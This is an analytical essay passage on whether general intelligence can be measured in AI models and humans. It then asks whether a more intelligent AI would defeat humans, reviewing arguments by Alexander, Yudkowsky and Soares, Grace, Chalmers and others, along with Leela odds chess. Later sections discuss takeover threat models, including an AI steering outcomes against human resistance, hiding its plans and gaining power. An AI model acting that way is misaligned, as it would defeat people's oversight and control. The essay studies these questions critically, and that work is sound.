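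These results don't exactly fit either of Epoch AI's worlds. Training can improve one skill at the expense of another, so developers can raise more than a single ability. But practice at puzzles can also help with algebra, so abilities are not entirely separate. Most of these experiments, however, used small models and added only a little practice after the model had already learned most of what it knew. Expanding the original training has a stronger effect and raises scores on most benchmarks, but the improvement is harder to interpret. The training text contains examples from almost every domain, so a larger model might improve at everything by learning each thing separately.

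In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and the new one succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's researchers said they had not explicitly trained it to do this, and that the ability came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic also reported much higher scores on many other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also concludes that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

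One would expect this kind of improvement in hacking in a deep world, but it is a mild case. Hacking is largely reading and writing code, so a model that has become better at programming ought to be better at hacking too. An improvement in negotiation would have been more surprising. The two models also differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate what caused the improvement.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather stop looking for a single ability. They separate generality, which is average performance over a wide range of tasks, from realism, the belief that some hidden property produces the performance. They imagine engineers each building a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports, while another assumes that athletic intelligence exists and tries to model it. Only the first engineer succeeds,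 and the researchers conclude that "Intelligence is not what enables generality".

That doesn't follow. An engineer can build a versatile robot without believing in a common ability, and the robot may still turn out to have one, such as good balance. But Dhar and her co-authors are right that average performance doesn't require assuming a common ability. In their sense, "general" is a label for a system's results.

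### People and models on the same scale

Everything so far concerns differences among AI models, but the claim that an AGI would beat humans compares a model with people. A factor that ranks models well may be useless for that comparison.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, highly skilled people working outside their own field scored about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Specialists in the field scored 81%, and the best model had reached almost 95% by August 2026. People do better than models on some visual puzzles. Three volunteers got nearly everything right on one such test that is hard for many models.

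Epoch AI's formula gives every benchmark a positive α_b, so it predicts that the test-taker with the higher C will score higher on every benchmark. If a volunteer beats a model at puzzles and the model beats the volunteer at science, no pair of values for C will fit both results.

In September 2026 a group of researchers tried to solve this by giving each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. In their version, the expected score on a benchmark is

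g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score that guessing would earn, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the four values of a say how much each ability counts. The researchers entered people as test-takers too, in nine groups from average humans to committees of experts.

The researchers named each of the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on it most purely. On "scientific knowledge and reasoning", the best models were above every group of humans, though the researchers thought this had more to do with remembering facts from a whole field than with doing science. On "agentic capabilities", which cover long practical tasks, the best models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On "fluid intelligence", which abstract puzzles measure, they had probably passed average humans but not experts. Humans appeared to lead on the fourth ability,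 which covered older question-answering tests, but this meant little because nobody had given those tests to the latest models.

The four-ability version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than the one-number index did. This is good evidence that one number is not enough for humans and models together, but much weaker evidence for these particular four abilities, because only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers got a single set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

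The first assumption is convenient, but it builds a kind of general superiority into the human side of the comparison, which is part of what researchers might hope to discover with such a study. Even with both assumptions, the humans' placement differed in four of the ten runs. In those runs, models were about to overtake every human group at practical tasks but had not yet caught up with the average person on abstract puzzles.

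Another difficulty is that factors describe differences, so they leave out whatever everyone in the sample shares. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, point out that an ability will not appear as a factor if all the models of a generation have it or all lack it. Having two legs is essential to running, but it explains none of the differences among sprinters. An ability that every person has and every model lacks could determine which does better on a task without appearing in either *g* or general capability.

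The team thinks this is one reason earlier analyses of language models disagreed, with one finding three factors, another finding one and Epoch AI finding two. It prefers to define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a task requires. Comparing those ratings with a model's ability profile predicts which tasks the model will get right. For 15 models, the predictions for unfamiliar kinds of task scored between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

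People and models can also get similar scores but find different things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a test in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. The 11 human participants did nearly perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several did very badly on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 with pictures and a written description that added no new information.

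Across all the tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the versions that people found harder. For the other eight, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models of their time, so models may become more like people in this respect as they improve, though the human sample was small.

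### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that ranking all minds on one line has always been a mistake. Like Legg and Hutter, they take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, but they think there is no principled way to weigh those goals and environments against one another. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because an AI may combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make.

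The weights given to different subjects can easily determine whether a person or an AI has the higher overall score. Suppose a person scores 3 out of 10 in science and 7 in puzzles, and an AI scores 8 and 4. The AI's average is higher, 6 to 5, if both subjects count equally, but the person's is higher, also 6 to 5, if puzzles count three times as much as science. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that for any plausible set of weights, another that is about as plausible will give a very different answer.

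One absurd failure doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. Failure in an environment where the system can't function doesn't show it either. A language model on a server in the desert without electricity can achieve nothing, and neither could a human in interstellar space. A high score on an IQ test is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show that a system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

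Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has less force against rankings of AI models. They say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated, and among models the correlations are strong. Their argument also allows some comparisons between AI and people. If the AI in the example improved to 8 in science and 9 in puzzles, it would be ahead of the person under any weights. The claim that an AGI would beat humans at nearly everything is a comparison of this kind, so it doesn't need a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems have a different architecture.

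*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly argues that AI's abilities look uneven to people largely because people use their own as the standard. It illustrates this with a joke about how a bat scientist might assess our species: "Humans: astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

### Why capability has no good unit

Even among AI models, a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this linearity comes from the choice of the curve σ. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The index's values also correlate at about 0.97 with simple rank, so they contain little information beyond the order of the models.

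Federiakin is more optimistic, arguing that item response theory, the family of methods to which Epoch AI's formula belongs, provides a real unit because it measures ability by the odds of answering correctly. This works when all the tests have the same α, because raising a model's capability by one unit then multiplies its odds of success by the same amount on every test. But Epoch AI's benchmarks have different values of α, so one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 where α is 1 and about 7.4 where α is 2. Even a perfect unit of this kind would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to the ability people care about.

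The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale, and the data don't establish which scale correctly measures how much better one model is than another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or a factor of about 16.

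Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability gives odd results. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes would make one update a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

The scale may also shift as the tests change. Progress on Epoch AI's index seems to speed up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning were introduced at about the same time. Their values of α, which measures how sharply a benchmark separates models, average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from testing models on what they had just become good at.

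Psychologists and AI researchers may be able to rank intelligence without having a unit for it, much as people could tell hot from cold long before thermodynamics gave temperature a proper unit. A ranking is enough for many purposes, such as forecasting which of two models will do better on the next benchmark. But Kruel asked about the "magnitude of the advantage" as well as its probability, and no existing scale of general capability can measure that magnitude.

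## From being more intelligent to winning

Even if general intelligence is an explanatory variable, a system can have more of it than its opponents and still lose, just as a heavy truck can lose a race to a lighter car with a less powerful engine. Anyone who infers that a more intelligent system would win needs a reason to think its intelligence will outweigh the other factors that affect the contest.

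### Dogs, humans and AI

Alexander's reason was a comparison between species. When Kruel objected, in the discussion of *The Futility of Intelligence*, that very high IQ doesn't bring power, Alexander replied that even the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny, and told him to think about humans and dogs. He said that a human leading one army would beat a dog leading the other every time, even if the dog had just as long to plan and could use everything that other dogs had made. He thought training wouldn't close the gap either, because if someone reads Clausewitz's *On War* to a dog, "it will just sit there, wagging its tail".

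The argument has three premises:

1. Humans beat dogs and chimpanzees at war, chess and politics because humans are more intelligent.
2. More intelligence keeps bringing more success above the human level.
3. An AI could be far above the human level.

If all three are true, an AI would beat humans for the same reason that humans beat dogs. Alexander needs only a ranking of intelligence for this, not a unit. But humans are at the top of the known range, so no existing animal can show whether the pattern continues above them.

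Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, defines intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. It compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that predicts and steers is intelligent, whatever it is made of. A machine that did both much better than humans could therefore bring about the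 outcomes it was steering towards, even if humans tried to prevent them.

We can score a prediction without knowing what the predictor wants. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky and a 20% chance of a grey one. If the score is the probability given to whatever happens, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. Claiming to be certain of blue averages 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring by the natural logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. The honest forecast then averages −0.50, while claiming to be 99% sure of blue averages −0.93.

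Unlike prediction, steering can be judged only against a goal. Ending up with pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice, who hates pineapple, and a success for Bob, who loves it. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference between prediction and steering to argue that training can make an AI's predictions more accurate without giving it the goals people want.

The contrast also affects whether their definition explains anything. "It beat us because it was better at steering the world" is close to Molière's answer about opium, since beating someone is a kind of successful steering. "It beat us because it predicted our moves better than we predicted its moves" does explain the win, because a tester could measure how well each side predicts the other before the contest.

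Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise by merging understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a journey will take but can't clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this objection. They count the stock market as good at prediction in one narrow domain, and the chess engine Stockfish as good at steering in another, without suggesting that either will take over the world. They also argue that excellent prediction requires some steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to plan experiments, and may find halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. But the definition is no evidence that a system that steers well in one domain will steer well in the rest.

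According to Häggström (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related complaint, that arguments for existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is coming concerns general intelligence, while the premise that it could pursue any goal concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at choosing means to an end. The same confusion is possible when arguing that a more intelligent AI would win against humans. High scores on many set tasks are evidence of general ability, but a contest with humans would test an AI's skill at pursuing one goal while people try to stop it.

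### Whether intelligence or culture put humans on top

Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that individual intelligence gave humans their position. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. She attributes Bob's power to what many generations discovered and passed on, and to banks, trade and instant messaging, which let huge numbers of people work together. She sees little sign that intelligence makes such a difference among people who live at the same time, since today's geniuses live much like everyone else.

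In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman likewise argue that Newton wasn't necessarily smarter than Archimedes, but was born later and could build on more work. By their figures, the scientific revolution increased the size of the economy 10,000-fold, and the people who achieved this had the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest defence of this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His examples include European explorers who starved where local people lived well. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals but had not inherited the knowledge of which plants to eat and how to prepare them.

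In the best-known experiment on the question, published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tasks to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that humans begin life with a special ability to learn from others rather than with greater intelligence of every kind. Adults may still have other advantages, since human reasoning develops for many years after the age of two.

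Defenders of Alexander's premise can answer that culture itself requires intelligence. Dogs have lived among humans for thousands of years without picking up arithmetic, and the dog that hears *On War* has the same access to Clausewitz as a cadet. A simple model shows how the two causes could work together. Suppose each generation discovers one new technique and passes on a fraction r of the techniques it knows. The number of techniques will settle at

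1 / (1 − r)

Suppose each generation of a species invents one new technique. A species that passes on 90% of its techniques to the next generation will end up with about 10, and one that passes on 99% will end up with about 100. A small improvement in the ability to learn from others can therefore produce a large difference in achievement after enough generations.

If something like this happened to humans, the first premise is true in the sense that a difference between brains started the process. But the gap between a space probe and a chimpanzee's termite stick would then greatly exaggerate the difference between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee, and that gap took many lifetimes to develop. Grace concludes that a single AI with human-level intelligence and no access to society would achieve almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

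But AI systems do have access to society's knowledge, or at least to what people have written down. Grace guesses that they would be better than humans at absorbing it and at coordinating with each other, which would leave them "in an even better position to compete" than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. The model is consistent with this, since a group that passed on 99.9% of its techniques would end up with 1,000. So the cultural account changes which system people should expect to win, from one brilliant machine to a large population of machines that share what they learn, without making an AI victory less likely in the long run.

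It also makes a sudden victory by one slightly superhuman system less plausible. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. Grace thinks people who expect such an AI to invent superior weapons by itself are comparing it with one human when they should compare it with a whole society. She notes one kind of exception. If many mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but none can solve problems of difficulty 10, society can't solve the harder problems either. The first AI to reach level 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have overtaken all of them together.

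### Whether the advantage continues above the human level

Kruel argued that humans are Turing complete, so an AI could not be to humans as humans are to dogs. A system is Turing complete if it can run any algorithm, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do this, but a dog can't. Kruel accepted that an AI might be faster and less biased than a human, but he argued that nothing would be beyond humans in the way that algebra is beyond dogs.

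Barak and Edelman also think humans have crossed this kind of threshold. In computing, once a system is universal, it is limited only by its total resources, not by how sophisticated each part is. They suggest that language, printing and the internet have done the same for humanity by letting many limited people work together on problems that none could solve alone.

Kruel's critics answered that "only" being faster could be decisive. A person who carries out one step of an algorithm per second would need about 32 years for a billion steps, while a processor at two billion cycles a second could do that many simple steps in about half a second. One commenter under *The Futility of Intelligence* suggested that an AI a billion times faster than a human could think, one after another, all the thoughts that humanity thinks in parallel. Another added that people make mistakes in long calculations.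 The first commenter also argued that an AI could run better algorithms, whereas human thinking revolves around social competition. To show what even a small improvement might do, this commenter guessed that people from any period since the invention of farming, if free of every bias we now know about, would need no more than a few centuries to overtake us technologically.

The critics have the stronger argument. Turing completeness concerns what a system could work out eventually, but winning a battle requires finding the right manoeuvre in time. Kruel is right, however, that the step from humans to AI need not repeat the step from dogs to humans, because a system can become universal only once. An AI's advantage might instead be that it does what humans can already do, but faster and more reliably.

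A different objection is that some games have a ceiling. In checkers, for example, perfect play guarantees at least a draw against anyone. The commenter who raised this example wondered whether "dealing with reality in general" might be similar, and whether there is a nearly perfect way to live and compete that consists of a limited list of ordinary skills, such as repaying cooperation with cooperation, planning supply lines and handling objects well. Bright people can master a profession quickly enough to get bored, which the commenter took as a sign that humans may already be fairly close to the ceiling.

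This would limit how well an AI could do, but humans could still lose. The commenter feared that "world bots", the real-world equivalent of chess programs, might be easy to build. They would win because humans carry out their plans poorly, die, and have to teach each new generation the basics again.

How much room there is for improvement depends on the task. Grace thinks there is almost none in noughts and crosses and very little in designing forks, which are already about 95% as good as they could be. Other tasks are too hard for even an AI to do much better. For example, it probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She expects more room where humans use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. In a competition, a small improvement can be valuable however good both sides already are, because only the difference between them matters. But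 rivals may respond, and Grace imagines that "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and conviction rates stay the same.

Barak and Edelman apply the point about weather to politics and business. They argue that these systems are chaotic, so beyond a certain time horizon the cleverest strategist can do no better than a simple rule of thumb. In the pinball machine, the returns to more precise measurement can diminish quickly. If uncertainty about the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce, someone who measures its starting position 1,000 times more precisely can predict only about four more bounces, because 5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125.

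That is a good argument against the idea of an AI that plans fifty moves ahead in world politics, but steering rarely depends on such plans. A driver can cross a city without predicting the traffic an hour from now, by responding to each street as it comes. A small advantage in each response can add up. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent encounters, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Real encounters may not be independent, and one big defeat may matter more than fifty small wins, but the better player can still win without either side seeing far ahead.

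### Chess without a rook

Chess engines have played many games in which they start missing a piece, and these show how much of a disadvantage superior skill can overcome. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) estimates that at the start of a game, a knight is worth roughly three pawns, a rook four and a queen eight. For decades, everyone assumed that a master with an extra rook could beat any opponent in a slow game.

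In November 2025, strong players at a Jerusalem chess club tested this against Leela, the engine whose network, researchers have found, looks ahead. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and could win cash prizes for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on one home computer. It started without a rook in 31 of the games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, and Leela performed like a player rated 2321.

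A player who starts a rook down would lose to an opponent who made no mistakes, however skilled the player was, so Leela's skill made up for the missing rook only because the humans made mistakes. Leela kept the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something, and then it gradually won back the lost material. The website Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with a strong engine's. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92%.

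More time to think is also a resource, and it helped the humans a great deal. In blitz games, with about three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela has played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Its performance rating in those games was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

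With a larger handicap, the engine can lose even in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. At first Leela scored over 86% against strong players. When the organiser allowed an extra second per move, several grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won 20–14. The extra second helped a lot because beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average.

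So a large enough advantage in resources can beat superhuman skill, but how large it must be depends on how good the weaker side is and how long it has to think. Nobody could have worked this out from knowing that Leela plays better chess than people.

Ordinary chess strength doesn't fully explain these results either. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler points out that in such games "playing the best moves is much less important than creating and maintaining tension". Leela often has to sacrifice still more material to give a human the chance to go wrong. Its developers trained special networks for playing without a piece and adjusted the search to take risks. In one month, the version that starts without a knight scored about 92% over 1,123 games against opponents with an average rating of 2389. An engine that always assumed perfect replies would have no reason to prefer a confusing losing position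 to a simple one. An AI with fewer resources than its human opponents would likewise need to be good at exploiting human errors specifically.

Chess may be a misleading guide to anything else, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues, because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple. The real world differs in ways that could help either side. An AI's plan could fail because it lacks information, but it could also hide the plan from people. A chess engine has only the pieces on the board, whereas an AI might earn money or win allies. But people facing a dangerous AI could try to cut off its electricity, while Leela's opponents could respond only with chess moves.

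### Capability and power

Kruel's second complaint is that the word "intelligence" is too vague to show how likely or how large the advantage is. This applies fully to the conclusion of Alexander's argument. Calling an AI "more intelligent" is like calling a player "higher-rated" without giving the ratings, since the lead could be 10 points or 400. Kruel also thought that Alexander underestimated how fragile an AI would be and how often raw power and luck decide a battle.

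Grace argues that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people get their way, and she knows of no reason why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh differences in all of these. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from enough to dominate them.

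Alexander replied to such evidence that all humans are about equally intelligent compared with dogs. Grace rejects this too. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst. The gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range isn't small compared with everything below it. If people differ that much in ability, the modest link between ability and power is evidence about how useful ability is. But some people practise chess for decades and others for a weekend, so chess ratings probably exaggerate how much people differ in general intelligence.

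Barak and Edelman use Swedish army tests to compare men in different occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. The executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs involving long-term strategy make less use of intelligence than jobs whose results others can check quickly.

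The same figures also contain some evidence for the other side. Men who ran larger companies tended to be more intelligent. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those of companies with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above. These are only correlations, and many clever people never want to run a company, but they suggest that intelligence helps people gain power and is far from sufficient. One of Kruel's critics assumed the same in betting that the world's 100 most powerful people have a much higher average IQ than the 100 least powerful.

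The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer not to reason from intelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, separates intelligence "into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power". Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A system may be capable of designing a bridge, but it has the power to build one only if somebody gives it money, land and permission. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

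Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people misjudge human ability, and that it depends less on biology than on tools, including AI. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for skill in forecasting contests, so it would be odd if they had reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant humans without tools, and that huge amounts of computation bring little extra benefit in forecasting, unlike in chess.

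The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and his colleagues count somewhat against the second prediction. AI increased people's donations to charity about three times as much as professional canvassers did, and the donors were giving away their own money. However, many people want to give to charity, so donating isn't clearly against their interests. The canvassers also had no AI tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as part of human ability.

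Barak and Edelman make the same comparison with a thought experiment about two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They doubt that the all-AI company would have a great advantage. A commenter on Grace's essay replied that if AI is better than a human, then AI plus AI is better than a human plus AI. That follows if the human and the AI do the same job, but not if the human contributes something the AI lacks, such as the legal right to sign contracts or the trust of investors. Grace calls untrustworthiness a serious disadvantage for AI systems, because people don't know what they value or how they will behave. She adds that AI systems might receive no wages and own no property, in which case the proceeds of their work would go to their owners.

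The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it exposes a weakness in Alexander's argument. His human general beats the dog partly because other humans will obey a human's orders. But the distinction doesn't establish that capability and power will stay separate. Some capabilities, such as persuasion, business and hacking, are ways of gaining power, and people may also give an AI power because it is useful. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits should be external, they are partly recommending a policy. A company that lets an AI manage its bank account has removed one of those limits without anyone improving the AI's design.

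Grace also tests the whole argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual could, yet people mostly keep them under some control. One can reply that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't intelligent enough to escape control. Grace answers that the argument about AI then has to include these differences, since AI systems and corporations would both be "more capable than any individual human".

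### Chalmers without a single measure of intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) shows that part of the argument can hold without a general measure of intelligence. He first gives the usual case for an intelligence explosion, which ends with machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then restates it for people who doubt that intelligence is a single property.

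The restatement uses two capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability. H is something people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) the highest amount it can create in another system. Chalmers needs three assumptions:

1. Humans can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′, so if system a has more G than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
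3. For any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds it.

Suppose that human programming ability is 100 and that humans can build a system with 110. The new system has 1.1 times as much G, so by the second assumption it can create a system with at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. That system can create one with at least 133, and after 49 generations G has passed 100 times the human level. The third assumption implies that H also rises without limit. No step uses the concept of intelligence or requires programming ability to be related to cooking or poetry.

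This improves on Alexander's argument because each assumption concerns a stated ability and could turn out to be false. Chalmers considers the second assumption the most crucial. If a 10% improvement led to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, G would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. He thinks such a failure is possible but not especially likely, since even modest differences in ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design.

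The second assumption also brings back the problem of units. Chalmers admits that if the original argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. His restatement has the same problem because it compares ratios. If each system in a series has 1.1 times the G of the one before, the logarithm of G rises by a constant amount each time, so the ratio between successive logarithms keeps shrinking. Calling G "programming ability" instead of "intelligence" doesn't settle which scale to use.

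The third assumption replaces the single property with a correlation, which might not hold. Chalmers says it is a "substantive open question" how far abilities correlate, and that correlations found among humans may not exist among machines. Any ability with a ceiling breaks the assumption as stated, since no amount of programming ability will make a system win at checkers against perfect play. He offers two ways to weaken the assumption. The correlation only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and G only has to correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, an excellent programmer who is bad at strategy might still write a program that is good at it.

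Finally, the conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", which include disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle, because people or the machines themselves might choose not to build the next generation. His conclusion is also about what systems would be able to do, by which he means what they would do if they were sufficiently motivated and the circumstances were reasonably favourable. In a war, humans would try to make the circumstances as unfavourable as possible.
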